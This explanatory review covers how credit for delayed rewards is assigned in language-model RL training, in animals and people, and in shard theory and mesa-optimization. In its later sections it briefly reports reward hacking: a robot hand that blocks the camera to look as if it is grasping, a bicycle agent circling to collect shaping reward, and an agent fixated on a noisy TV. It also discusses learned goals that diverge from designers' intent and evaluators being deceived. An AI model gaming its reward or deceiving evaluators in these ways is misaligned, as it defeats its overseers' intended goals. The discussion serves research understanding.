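Across five sets of math problems, GRPO-λ raised average accuracy over GRPO for all four models that Parthasarathi and colleagues tested. The gains ranged from 1.2 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 5.8 points for one with 3 billion. The version with extra weight at the beginning consistently did better than GRPO in training and sometimes better than the ordinary trace. But GRPO-λ was less stable than GRPO and makes larger updates, and the researchers limited the penalty for failed responses to keep training stable. The improvement may therefore not come entirely from where GRPO-λ assigns credit.

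Mou and colleagues tested the ordinary trace without that limit on penalties, with mixed results. It scored about half a point lower than GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points lower on an 8-billion-parameter model. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored about 5 points higher than GRPO with λ = 0.99.

Their own method changes the trace in two ways. PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far an update can move the policy. Once a token's probability has changed too much, the token drops out of the update, and in a simple trace it also loses any credit from later tokens. The new method applies the limit to the later token instead, so the earlier one can still get credit after its own direct update has stopped. The method also gives this additional credit only to the 20 percent of tokens in each response where the model's prediction was least certain, while the rest get just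 their normal GRPO credit.

Mou and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem was correct. The selective method beat GRPO by 1.8 points on the smallest model and 6.2 on the middle one, and its responses were shorter. On the largest model, it led by an average of 2.6 points over three tests, but the results were uneven, with a score 11 points below GRPO's on the 2024 AIME problems and 15 points above it on the 2025 problems.

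The choice of tokens made a considerable difference. The model with 4 billion parameters scored 64.7 when the researchers selected the uncertain tokens and 61.1 when they selected the same share at random. Distance from the end can't explain this result, since with λ = 0.9 a selected token's weight is nearly constant except in the last 20 or so tokens. The method seems to help mainly by giving more credit to points where the model could easily have written something else.

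### Deciding which turns deserve credit

Several methods for training agents are meant to score each turn by what it contributed. They keep the final outcome in the update but define contribution differently, and the definition determines how far back credit can reach.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by how predictable the correct answer has become. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates the probability of the correct answer given everything in the run so far. A turn gets positive credit if it makes that answer more likely. Halving the remaining gap earns the same credit whether the gap was large or small. The credits for individual turns add up to the total change from start to finish, so an agent can't earn more by adding pointless searches.

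This measure can miss useful searches, because a search may return only a list of links, and the answer may not become more likely until the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each turn some credit for progress made in the next two. With the researchers' settings, a search gets about a third of the credit for an improvement one turn later and about a quarter if the improvement comes two turns later. On a test of difficult web research, an agent with 4 billion parameters scored 30.0 with no turn-level credit, 34.7 and 35.6 with moderate look-ahead, and 28.9 with the longest look-ahead tested. These scores come from single training runs, so the small drop below 30.0 may be chance, but passing credit further back evidently didn't keep helping.

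TRACE also has a mild recency bias. With the reported settings, it gives the last three tool calls 20 to 32 percent more credit for the final outcome than earlier turns. An early decision whose benefit appears ten turns later gets no progress credit for that benefit, only the flat credit for the outcome.

In Zhong and colleagues' ProCAP method, a separate language model that training doesn't change judges whether each turn followed the task's requirements, made proper use of what the agent already knew, and made progress. Fixed rules turn these judgments into credit for the turn. For example, progress earns 0.5, but breaking a core requirement brings the credit down to −0.9 whatever else the turn achieved. Averaged over three sets of agent tasks, ProCAP scored 4.1 points higher than GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model and 9.9 points higher with a 9-billion-parameter model.

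The judge normally sees up to five earlier turns and none of the later ones, so it can recognize a sensible plan but not check whether the plan worked. Zhong and colleagues tested whether also showing it five later turns, which could help it trace delayed effects, would improve results. The later turns raised AppWorld completion from 51.3 to 54.5 percent when the judge saw only the agent's actions and their results. When the judge also saw the agent's written reasoning, they lowered completion from 51.5 to 49.7 percent, perhaps because the extra text distracted the judge from the turn it was judging.

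*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) returns to learned value estimates. Its method, FACTOR, restarts the agent from a few points in the middle of a run and lets it continue several times, to estimate how promising each situation was. A small value model learns from these continuations. An action's credit is its TD error, with the first and last values adjusted so that the credits in a run add up to the run's overall advantage. A second step divides each action's credit among its tokens without changing the total. FACTOR has no fixed limit on how early a decision can get credit, but the accuracy of that credit depends on the value model.

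FACTOR beat a closely matched baseline by 2.2 points in a household environment, 2.4 in online shopping and 4.2 in a science environment, which had the longest tasks. Replacing its action-level credit removed most of the benefit. Shuffling the credits among actions lowered the science score by 4.0 points, so it mattered which actions received credit as well as how much they received in total. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the baseline, but the baseline still did worse when trained for the same computing time.

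### Early plans and final steps

In the most common setup, with flat credit and no discount, a language model's early plan gets the same credit as its final step. But how much training changes a token's probability also depends on how uncertain the model was. Once a model has finished its reasoning, it is often nearly sure how to write down the answer, so the probabilities of these last tokens have little room to change. An early choice between two approaches may have much more room. Training could therefore quite possibly change early plans more than final steps, though none of these studies measured the two separately.

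Recency bias appears in this setup when developers set λ or γ below 1. A lower λ in the value targets delays accurate credit for early tokens, and a lower γ makes early turns in long runs count for less. Both changes are easy to undo, and ProCredit's results are a good reason to be careful with γ.

Turn-level credit may be harder to get right, because it favors turns whose benefits show up quickly. If an agent spends its first turns reading documentation, those turns may pass no checks, make the answer no more predictable and raise a judge's rating only slightly, even if they later save the agent from failure. ProCredit handles this case fairly well, since its undiscounted return passes all later progress back to the turns before it. A method that counts progress over only the next few turns has to credit the reading through the final outcome. The distance that matters then is between a decision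 and the first visible sign of progress, which may come long before the final reward.

All these studies measure how well models complete tasks, so they provide little evidence about what the models value. The agents that Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained with γ = 0.95 stopped sooner and failed more of the hard tasks. They might have acquired a general preference for finishing quickly, or they might never have learned what the extra turns could achieve, and their success rates would look the same in either case.

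## How does delay weaken reinforcement in animals and people?

In animals, delaying a reward by even a few seconds can make it much less effective. Psychologists call this decline in learning with longer delays the *delay-of-reinforcement gradient*. The flat, undiscounted credit common in language-model training doesn't weaken with delay.

### The gradient and how signals flatten it

Grice (1948), in *The Relation of Secondary Reinforcement to Delayed Reward in Visual Discrimination Learning*, let hungry rats choose between a black alley and a white one. The white alley led to food, but the rats had to wait in a gray compartment before reaching a gray goal box, so they couldn't tell whether they had chosen correctly until they got there. Without a delay, they learned within a few dozen trials. Even half a second slowed them down, and with 5 seconds they needed hundreds of trials. Most of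 the rats with a 10-second delay had still not learned after more than a thousand.

Other rats also waited 5 seconds, but their goal box was the same color as the alley they had chosen, and they learned much faster. They always ate in white surroundings, so white became a *conditioned reinforcer*, something that strengthens behavior because reward has regularly followed it. Entering the white alley then brought some reinforcement immediately, although the food was still 5 seconds away.

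A brief signal can have a similar effect on behavior an animal has already learned. Schaal and Branch (1988), in *Responding of Pigeons Under Variable-Interval Schedules*, studied pigeons that pecked a key for food. Delaying the food by 1 second made the birds peck less. When the key turned red for half a second right after the peck that earned the food, pecking returned to its earlier rate, and it stayed near that rate with delays of 3 and 9 seconds. With a delay of 27 seconds, the brief signal no longer worked, but the birds pecked more when the signal lasted for the whole delay.

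TD learning offers a simple explanation. Once the red light predicts food, its appearance produces a positive TD error, much as picking up the key did in the key-to-door task. This error strengthens the peck that came just before the light.

Delay weakens some kinds of learning more than others. Rats, for example, learn to avoid a new flavor even if they become ill hours after tasting it. Delay also gives an animal time to do other things, so experiments like Grice's can't show whether learning weakens because of the time itself or because of what the animal does during it.

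### What people learn from a single reward

One-step TD moves the effect of a reward back one step per episode, while eligibility traces let the effect reach several earlier decisions at once. The difference is clearest after the first reward. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed a task to look for it at that point.

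Participants moved through a set of six states, each represented by a picture, a sound or a location on the screen. In every state they chose one of two buttons, trying to find a goal. Unknown to them, their first three choices always led to the goal, whichever buttons they pressed, so everyone first reached it without knowing the correct path. The computer then kept those buttons as the correct ones for the rest of the task.

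The second episode started somewhere new but led straight back to a state from the first. Half the time this was the state one step from the goal, where learning with or without traces predicts that people will tend to repeat the rewarded choice. The other half, it was the state two steps away. One-step TD has learned nothing about that state yet, so it predicts that people will choose at random. People repeated their earlier choice there 85 percent of the time. In a control experiment with no reward between the two visits, they repeated it only 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. A single reward was therefore enough to strengthen a choice, even with another choice in between.

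The participants' pupil responses were consistent with this result. Their pupils widened more the second time they saw the state two steps from the goal, and the difference appeared about a second after the state was shown. Other people watched replays of the same sequences and pressed buttons that had no effect. Their pupils didn't show this difference at that state, so familiarity alone doesn't explain it.

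Lehmann and colleagues then fitted learning algorithms to the choices from all seven episodes. Algorithms with traces fitted best, and λ was estimated at 0.69 for locations, 0.81 for pictures and 0.96 for sounds. When they let the trace fade with time instead of steps, its time constant was about 10 seconds, or two to three decisions, so a choice made 10 seconds before the reward would keep about 37 percent of its eligibility.

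The experiment is strong evidence against pure one-step learning, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. People might have mentally replayed the first episode after reaching the goal, which would have the same effect as a trace. The researchers also didn't systematically vary the time between decisions, so they couldn't tell whether the trace fades with elapsed time or with the number of decisions.

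In *What to Choose Next?*, Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017) varied the delay between an action and the next picture as people searched for a goal among 11 pictures, with four possible actions at each. Delays of 0.5, 2 or 8 seconds made no significant difference to how many episodes 11 people completed or how quickly they found shorter routes. For another 12 people, delays of up to 6 seconds did not affect how many choices they needed to complete 50 episodes. Tartaglia and colleagues concluded that the trace fades with the number of decisions, not with elapsed time.

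If the trace faded with a fixed time constant of 10 seconds, about 9 percent of it would remain after three gaps of 8 seconds, compared with 86 percent after three gaps of half a second. That difference should have slowed learning. But the groups were small, and the fitted λ did differ significantly at the longest gap, which suggests that time had some effect. Models based on memorized routes or on planning with a learned map also fitted the choices better than the model with traces. People may have remembered which action led where, and that memory could easily last 8 seconds.

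More recent evidence comes from a task without rewards. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) analyzed the reaction times of 535 people who each identified 1,500 stimuli in a partly predictable order. People respond faster to what they expect, so their reaction times show what they have learned to predict. The paper modeled these predictions with a *successor representation*, which estimates how often each state will follow the present one, giving less weight to later visits. An algorithm can learn this representation with the same one-step updates and traces it would use to learn a value estimate.

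The fitted λ was between 0.64 and 0.79. In a more direct test, people saw a stimulus followed two steps later by a target. When the target soon afterwards came immediately after that stimulus, they responded about 30 milliseconds faster than in comparable sequences without the earlier pairing. A trace would produce this speedup, but one-step learning wouldn't. A similar test for bootstrapping found no significant effect. However, the model fitted somewhat less well with λ fixed at 1, so Kahn and colleagues don't rule out bootstrapping altogether.

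These results suggest that people assign credit for a reward to several earlier steps at once. The evidence is weaker on whether that credit fades with elapsed time or with the number of decisions in between. Only the first two studies gave people a goal to reach.

### Traces at the synapse

Neuroscientists have found a process in the brain that could act as an eligibility trace. When one neuron helps activate another, the synapse between them enters a temporary state in which it can change. If dopamine, a chemical messenger that the brain releases in response to rewards, arrives before that state fades, the synapse becomes stronger.

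Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) measured this window in *A Critical Time Window for Dopamine Actions on the Structural Plasticity of Dendritic Spines*. In the mouse striatum, a brain region important for learning from reward, dopamine enlarged the receiving side of a synapse only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the synapse was active.

Other brain areas have different windows. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015) found that dopamine could reverse the effect of earlier activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, so that a firing pattern that would normally have weakened a synapse strengthened it instead. Lehmann and colleagues note that some traces in the hippocampus last for minutes. Most of the other traces they list, including those in the striatum, last somewhat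 less than the 10 seconds they estimated from behavior.

A 2-second window is too short to connect many actions directly to their rewards. An animal could still learn over longer delays if a conditioned reinforcer triggered dopamine release within the window, or if the animal recalled the action when the reward came.

### Dopamine neurons that discount at different rates

According to the leading theory, dopamine carries a temporal-difference (TD) error. Dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected reward, and once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue. In the standard version of the theory, a single discount factor determines how much a cue for a distant reward is worth.

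Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found instead that discount factors vary among dopamine neurons. They trained mice with four odors that signaled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odor with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The study's 2023 preprint reports an average discount factor of 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation below the average would give a reward 3.75 seconds away about 2 percent of its full weight, while a neuron one standard deviation above would give it about 38 percent.

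Exponential discounting fitted the individual neurons better than hyperbolic discounting. Averaging over many neurons could still produce the hyperbolic choices of whole animals. The researchers also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved down a virtual corridor toward a reward. The neurons' discount factors had a correlation of 0.45 across the two tasks, so the rate seems to be partly a property of the cell.

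The rates also vary between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats reflect longer time horizons in the lower part of the striatum and shorter ones toward its upper, outer part. Different circuits may therefore assign credit for the same reward over different periods.

Masset and colleagues simulated a maze to show why this variety could be useful. The important reward was far away at one fork and close at another, with small random rewards elsewhere. After limited experience, a high discount factor worked better at the first fork and a low one worked better at the second, where it reduced noise from later rewards. An agent that learned with one discount factor chose correctly 83 percent of the time at best, while an agent with two did so 94 percent of the time.

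### Looking back from a reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rival theory, in which animals learn by searching their memory for what came before an important event rather than by passing predictions backward. If a cue preceded rewards more often than chance would predict, the animal infers that the cue may cause them and uses this inference to predict future rewards. On this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

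Jeong and colleagues compared the two theories in 11 tests on mice, and say that all of them favored theirs. In one of the two tests that concern delay directly, mice had learned that a tone came 3 seconds before sugar water, and the researchers lengthened the gap to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. At the average discount factor Masset and colleagues measured, the extra 6 seconds should have cut the reward's discounted value by about 97 percent. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though the mice in the odor experiment could compare four delays and these mice experienced only one at a time.

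In the other test, one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted the reward. The dopamine responses to both cues grew together at first, whereas one-step TD predicts that the response to the second cue will grow first and then move back to the first cue. This is good evidence against credit moving back one step at a time, but weaker evidence against TD errors in general, because a TD learner with long eligibility traces would also learn about both cues together.

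*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell et al., 2025) defends the TD account. Mice learned that water followed an odor 75 percent of the time. The researchers then gave some mice extra water without warning and gave others extra water after a different odor. In both groups, half of all rewards now followed the original odor, so if mice learned by looking back from each reward to what preceded it, both groups should have responded less to that odor. But only the mice given water without warning licked less in response to it, and their dopamine response also fell more than the other group's.

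TD learning can explain this result if the mice also learn what to expect between trials. Unannounced rewards raise that expectation, so the odor improves on it less. If an odor announces every reward, the mice have little reason to expect one without it. However, a version of TD learning with perfect timing between trials wrongly predicted a weaker response in both groups. Jeong and colleagues had already objected that TD models are hard to refute when researchers can choose how the animal represents its situation.

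Supporters of the retrospective theory also have an explanation for the odor experiment. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a 2026 preprint, suggests that mice may treat two odors that precede the same reward as partly the same cue. If so, every reward would still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the original association.

The best evidence for the retrospective theory may come from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which kept the short delay between tone and reward the same but varied the time between trials. Mice with one minute between trials needed 94 pairings on average to learn, and mice with ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups took about an hour and a half of training. The amount learned per reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards from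 30 to 600 seconds. With an hour between trials, mice needed 3.6 pairings, more than the 1.3 that proportional scaling predicted.

The retrospective model predicts this proportion because it updates the association only when a reward comes. If rewards are rarer, each one has to change the association more so that the learner draws on the same span of past experience. The TD model that Burke and colleagues tested did not reproduce the rule. When they built the rule into that model's learning rate, it fit the behavior much better, but still slightly less well than the retrospective model.

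Researchers have not settled which theory is right, but the two overlap in how they treat delay. The retrospective model also relies on memories of earlier cues that fade with time, as Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. The main difference is that Jeong and colleagues assume the relevant timescale lengthens with the usual interval between rewards. A delay of 10 seconds would then be long when rewards come every 20 seconds and short when they come every 10 minutes.

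### Bringing the responsible choice back to mind

People can also learn from outcomes that come long after any likely trace has faded, if they remember which choice was responsible. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning* (Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues, 2025), 20 people in a brain scanner chose between two shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that changed over time. In one condition, they saw the outcome of each choice after a delay, and in the other, they had to make another choice before seeing it.

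In the second condition, participants would have credited the wrong choice if they had linked each gift card to the choice closest to it in time. They mostly avoided this mistake and based later decisions on the choice that had produced the card, although they linked choice and card less strongly than in the simpler condition.

The scans suggest how they did it. In the simpler condition, when the outcome appeared, activity in the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, showed which shape the person had chosen. With another choice in between, the researchers couldn't detect the responsible choice this way. But the frontal pole, an area at the very front of the brain, held the newer choice while the person was seeing the outcome of the older one. The more clearly it did so, the more clearly the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represented that choice when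 its own outcome arrived.

Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall (2023), in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, found that people differ in how precisely they link a result to the choice that produced it. Their 28 participants invested money with four partners in one task and four slot machines in another. The researchers estimated how precisely people credited each result to the right partner or machine, where 1 means the result changed their opinion of only that one and 0 means it affected all four equally. The average was 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for machines, and people spread blame for losses more widely than credit for gains. Those who assigned credit more precisely also had more distinct patterns of brain activity for each partner or machine.

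Both studies are correlational, but damage to the orbitofrontal cortex provides some causal evidence. Witkowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys with such damage credited rewards to choices that hadn't produced them. Recall therefore seems to play the same role in people as temporal value transport does in an artificial agent, with the same weakness when people remember the wrong choice.

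### Do early actions in a chain track what the reward is worth?

While these studies measure how strongly a reward reinforces an earlier action, experiments on chains of actions test what happens when the reward later loses its value. Balleine, Garner and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational Control of Heterogeneous Instrumental Chains*, trained hungry rats to perform two different actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get food. They then tested the rats when they were no longer hungry, without giving them any food. The rats immediately performed the second action less, but they performed the first less only if they had previously eaten that food while full and so had learned that it was worth little to them in that state.

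*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on Instrumental Behaviors in a Discriminated Heterogeneous Chain* (Thrailkill and Bouton, 2017) found a similar difference. After the researchers paired the food with illness, rats performed the second action less but kept performing the first. In earlier experiments, the researchers had stopped rewarding the second action until the rats gave it up, which also weakened the first. The first action apparently depended more on the chance to perform the second than on the food.

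An animal can choose an action by looking ahead to its outcome or by relying on a value it learned earlier. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems*, propose that looking ahead is easier and more reliable from the last action in a sequence than from the first, so an animal will fall back on stored values sooner for the first. But distance may not be the only reason the two actions differ. Corbit and Balleine (2003), in *Instrumental and Pavlovian Incentive Processes Have Dissociable Effects on Components of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found that a cue for food increased the second action but not the first. Hunger and food cues may affect actions close to food without any calculation about the outcome.

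### What carries over to artificial learners

The synaptic windows depend on chemistry, whereas a training program can store a whole episode and credit any part of it later. The windows are therefore no reason to expect a language model to neglect its early tokens.

Conditioned reinforcement is more general and should occur in any learner that uses TD errors. But GRPO has no value estimates, so when it scores only final answers, an intermediate result that reliably leads to success gives the earlier tokens no extra credit. Developers who reward intermediate progress are manually adding something like a conditioned reinforcer.

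The benefit of using several discount factors should also carry over, since Masset and colleagues demonstrated it in artificial agents. The spacing rule probably won't carry over automatically, because most training algorithms don't adjust the size of an update based on the time since the last reward.

The results on action chains could apply to agents that plan. A policy that only maps situations to actions can't adjust any of its actions, first or last, to a change in the reward's value until it gets more training or its input reflects the change. An agent that plans could change its last action sooner than its first, as the rats did, if its predictions become less reliable with each step.

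## Do learned values attach to what comes just before reward?

The rats that had learned a chain of two actions kept performing the first one after their food had lost its value, apparently because it still let them perform the second. This kind of learning could lead an agent to value whatever regularly comes shortly before reward, instead of the outcome its designers intended. Shard theory describes how this might happen.

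### A baby learns to want juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in a 2022 essay, *The shard theory of human values*. They assume that the brain starts with few built-in preferences, learns a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next, and strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to reward. Similar past rewards form a *shard*, which is a set of influences on decisions that becomes active in certain situations.

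Their main example is a baby who gets a reward when she tastes sugar.

1. At first she has no useful model of the room. She happens to pick up a juice pouch in front of her and drink from it. The reward strengthens a simple reflex to reach for juice when she sees it.
2. Later she can keep track of a pouch that is behind her. She happens to turn around, sees the juice, and the reflex does the rest. The reward strengthens turning around as well as reaching.
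3. Later still she can plan. Rewards now also strengthen the thoughts that steer her plans toward juice, such as remembering where her parents keep it. If several shards are active at once, each pushes for the plans it favors.

Pope and Turner expect the child to end up valuing juice, not the reward signal in her brain. The thoughts that led her to the sugar were about juice, and she had no concept of a reward signal. She therefore plans to reach situations that contain juice. A way to trigger the reward without juice would have little appeal, at least until she had tried it.

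This argument holds only if reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it. Turner later withdrew the claim that it does so in policy-gradient methods generally, so for artificial networks the juice story is a hypothesis that needs testing.

The example also shows why longer-range behavior would grow backward from reward. Turning around leads to a reward only if the baby then takes the juice. If she reaches for visible juice one time in twenty, turning around brings a reward one time in twenty. Once she reaches nine times in ten, turning around is 18 times as likely to be rewarded. She can learn to reach before she learns to turn around because adults often put juice right in front of her. This calculation doesn't involve delay. An early step brings little reward until the later steps work, just as the key was worth little to an agent that rarely tried the door. Value estimates also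 spread backward slowly, which would add to the effect.

But the example doesn't show that the value attaches to juice *because* juice comes just before reward. Juice is also present at every stage, whether it is behind the baby, in front of her or in her hand. She might value it because it is close to the reward in time, because it is there whenever she gets the reward, or because a bright pouch is easy to recognize.

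### Impatience as an effect of context

Pope and Turner use the same idea to explain why people seem to discount the future. Someone trying to eat well may avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. A person who simply weighed sweets against health would decide what to buy and have no reason to avoid the aisle. Under shard theory, seeing sweets activates a shard that is fairly inactive while the person is planning the trip, so the other shards steer the person away from the aisle.

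The preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting describes could have a similar cause. An offer of money now may activate shards that immediate rewards formed, while an offer for next year activates others. The person's apparent impatience would then come from the difference in context rather than from a discount rate.

Pope and Turner admit that this explanation is incomplete, because they can't yet say why near and distant opportunities activate different shards. Without that, their account mostly redescribes the reversal. It would gain support if cues mattered separately from delay. If they do, hiding the sweets without changing how soon people can eat them should make people more patient, whereas a formula that depends only on delay predicts no change.

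### Objections to shard theory

One objection from psychology and neuroscience is that conditioning is only one of the ways people learn. They also imitate others, remember facts and follow advice, and their conscious goals affect what they pay attention to. Past rewards do capture attention without a conscious decision. In one set of experiments, people's eyes were drawn to colored circles that had earned them money before. But a person on a diet can decide not to drink juice, and sometimes succeeds. Most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. If so, many human values didn't form by spreading backward from a reward to what came before it.

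Pope's view is compatible with this. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, he said that in both people and language models, most of cognition comes from learning to predict, with a little reinforcement learning to direct it. He also thinks that feedback from other people shapes which of their preferences people endorse. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens any prediction based on time from reward. A child who adopts a value from a story may never have received a reward close in time to the thing she now values. Similarly, a language model begins reinforcement learning with concepts of distant outcomes that it learned from text.

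The answer also depends on what counts as a value. Pope includes both the plans that first come to mind and the preferences people use to compare plans. If people are asked how to get their mother out of a burning building, they will think of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that plans also come to mind because they are easy or familiar. Pope replied that people mostly use the word "values" for tendencies that they and those around them endorse. By that standard, a reflex to grab juice is hardly a value, and experiments on actions close to reward are weaker evidence about values than they seem.

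Credit can also go to the wrong thing. When people rewarded a simulated robot hand for appearing to grasp an object, it learned to place itself between the object and the camera. Looking successful came just before the reward, and the hand didn't need to hold the object to get it. Pope and Turner suspect that the brain's basic method of assigning credit is crude too, but that people learn to do it better. The studies in which people recalled the responsible choice when its outcome arrived support this.

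Defenders of the theory add that if it is right, a process with these flaws produced ordinary human decency, so crude credit assignment does not by itself rule out good values. This is reassuring about artificial learners only if they share whatever keeps the errors small in people. The errors may stay small because people are hard to deceive reliably, but that check would not apply to a system much more capable than its evaluators.

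One objection partly extends the theory. In an example from the online discussion of the essay, a man who cares about mathematics studies it every evening. One evening he takes ketamine that someone has given him before he starts work. The session goes very badly, but he enjoys himself, so the reward strengthens his decision to take ketamine before studying. He also learns that ketamine ruins his studying. A single reward strengthens the decision only slightly, while his already strong attachment to mathematics now gives him a reason not to take the drug again, so overall he becomes less likely to take ketamine before studying.

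Something that comes just before a reward therefore does not always become valued. An agent with a model of the world can learn from one experience what an action leads to, and can then avoid the action before credit from rewards strengthens it much. This depends on the agent having an older value strong enough to stop the behavior before many more rewards follow, and addiction shows that it can fail.

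A participant in the same discussion proposed an experiment on artificial agents. A game first rewards an agent for jumping high. It then introduces green potions that weaken the agent's jumps but multiply its reward, so that drinking them increases the total. The participant tentatively guessed that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them. An ordinary policy-gradient agent seems unlikely to keep avoiding them, because each potion that increases reward makes drinking more likely, and nothing in the update preserves an older preference for high jumps. An agent that plans with a learned model might keep avoiding them, particularly if it stopped drinking early and so collected few of the rewards that would change its preference.

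Shard theory is hard to test directly in people because a person's shards would depend on a lifetime of rewards that no experimenter has recorded. Its defenders suggest testing its assumptions instead, such as whether the brain does reinforcement learning. But those assumptions could all be true even if values attach to something other than what comes just before reward. Artificial agents are better subjects for this question because researchers control everything that happens to them in training.

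### Stand-ins before and after the intended outcome

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider a trained system that searches for plans that serve a goal of its own. As in the key-to-door task, the system's good behavior in training doesn't show what its goal is.

They illustrate this with two cleaning robots. One values sweeping dusty floors. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well in training, but it would scatter the dust again if that let it keep sweeping. The other values having dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors because that is the easiest way to get dust, but it would also vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

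Hubinger and colleagues call the sweeping case "side-effect alignment" and the dust case "instrumental alignment". The names are easy to mix up because people often call a useful step toward a goal instrumental. Here the word means that the robot does the cleaning its designers want as a means to its own end. Only the sweeping robot has a proximal proxy, something that comes before the intended outcome and is pursued in its place. Dust in the vacuum cleaner is a result of cleaning, so learned goals can come before or after the outcome that earns the reward. In the most general case, the learned goal and the designers' goal need only share a cause that raises both during training.

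In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that values pressing the button and one that values lamplight will behave identically, so selecting for good behavior can't favor one over the other. The timing of the reward could, in principle, because the reward arrives when the lamp turns on, ten seconds after the button press.

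If values simply attached to whatever was closest to the reward, this agent should come to value the lamp, as its designers intended, since the button is closer to the decision. Closeness to reward becomes a problem when the reward comes before the outcome that matters, for example when a person approves a plan whose results appear a year later.

Hubinger and colleagues give a computational reason to expect stand-ins close to the decision. An agent that cares only about a remote goal has to work out, each time it acts, how its options affect that goal. If training has already given it good stand-ins, it can put its effort into pursuing them. Their extreme example is a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To see why she shouldn't stub her toe, she would have to realize that it might slightly reduce her chance of having children twenty years later, which is far harder than disliking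 pain.

They also expect stand-ins to develop first. To pursue a remote goal through a nearer step, an agent needs to know how its actions affect the step and how the step affects the goal. The second is useless without the first. The baby learns to reach before she learns to turn around for a similar reason. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether the agent later moves on to the intended goal.

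### When a stand-in reward helps, and when it takes over

Engineers often add rewards for intermediate steps. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. According to *reward shaping* (2021), a set of online study notes, the agent got rewards for progress toward the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so riding in circles brought more reward than reaching the goal.

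For example, suppose the goal is 1,000 meters away, each meter of progress earns 0.01, and arriving earns 5. Riding straight there earns 15. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle 50 meters across, it gets about 50 meters closer during half of each lap and moves away during the other half. With no penalty for moving away, each lap earns 0.5. After 30 laps, the circling agent has also earned 15, and it can keep going. Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged avoids this, because a closed loop then earns nothing.

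The bicycle agent rode in circles because its reward function rewarded doing so, which shows how designers can reward the wrong thing. People sometimes cite it as a case of an agent learning to value a nearby stand-in for its goal, but it doesn't show how an agent comes to value something its designers didn't reward. Added rewards for novelty can also keep an agent watching a noisy television screen, because the screen always shows something new. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) give broad conditions under which added rewards do only limited harm.

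A well-chosen stand-in can also help an agent with limited foresight. Suppose a planning agent in the key-to-door task can look only three steps ahead. At the start it sees no reward whether it takes the key or not, so it picks at random and gets the reward in half its episodes. If its designers add a small internal reward for taking the key, it will take the key and get the reward at the door every time. An agent that could look ten steps ahead would do as well without the internal reward.

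In this example, the useful stand-in is nine steps away from the reward. The two explanations for proximal proxies predict different results. Fading credit would attach value to the door, which is close to the reward, while short foresight would attach it to the key, which is close to the decision.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested altered rewards on planning agents. A simulated bird foraged for worms at the ends of three corridors and had to look up to eight steps ahead to see the next one. The researchers gave it an extra reward for actions it hadn't taken recently in the same place, then searched for the weighting of the two rewards that led it to eat the most worms.

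With no lookahead, the bird moved at random, so no reward could help it. With eight or more steps of lookahead, it already did best when rewarded only for eating. In between, the additional reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as two more steps of lookahead.

In a second experiment, the bird could look far enough ahead but couldn't see a worm until it was standing on it:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
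|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 74.5 |
| Kept track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The best weighting put 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on eating. The bird did better when it was rewarded mostly for novelty, even though it didn't lack foresight.

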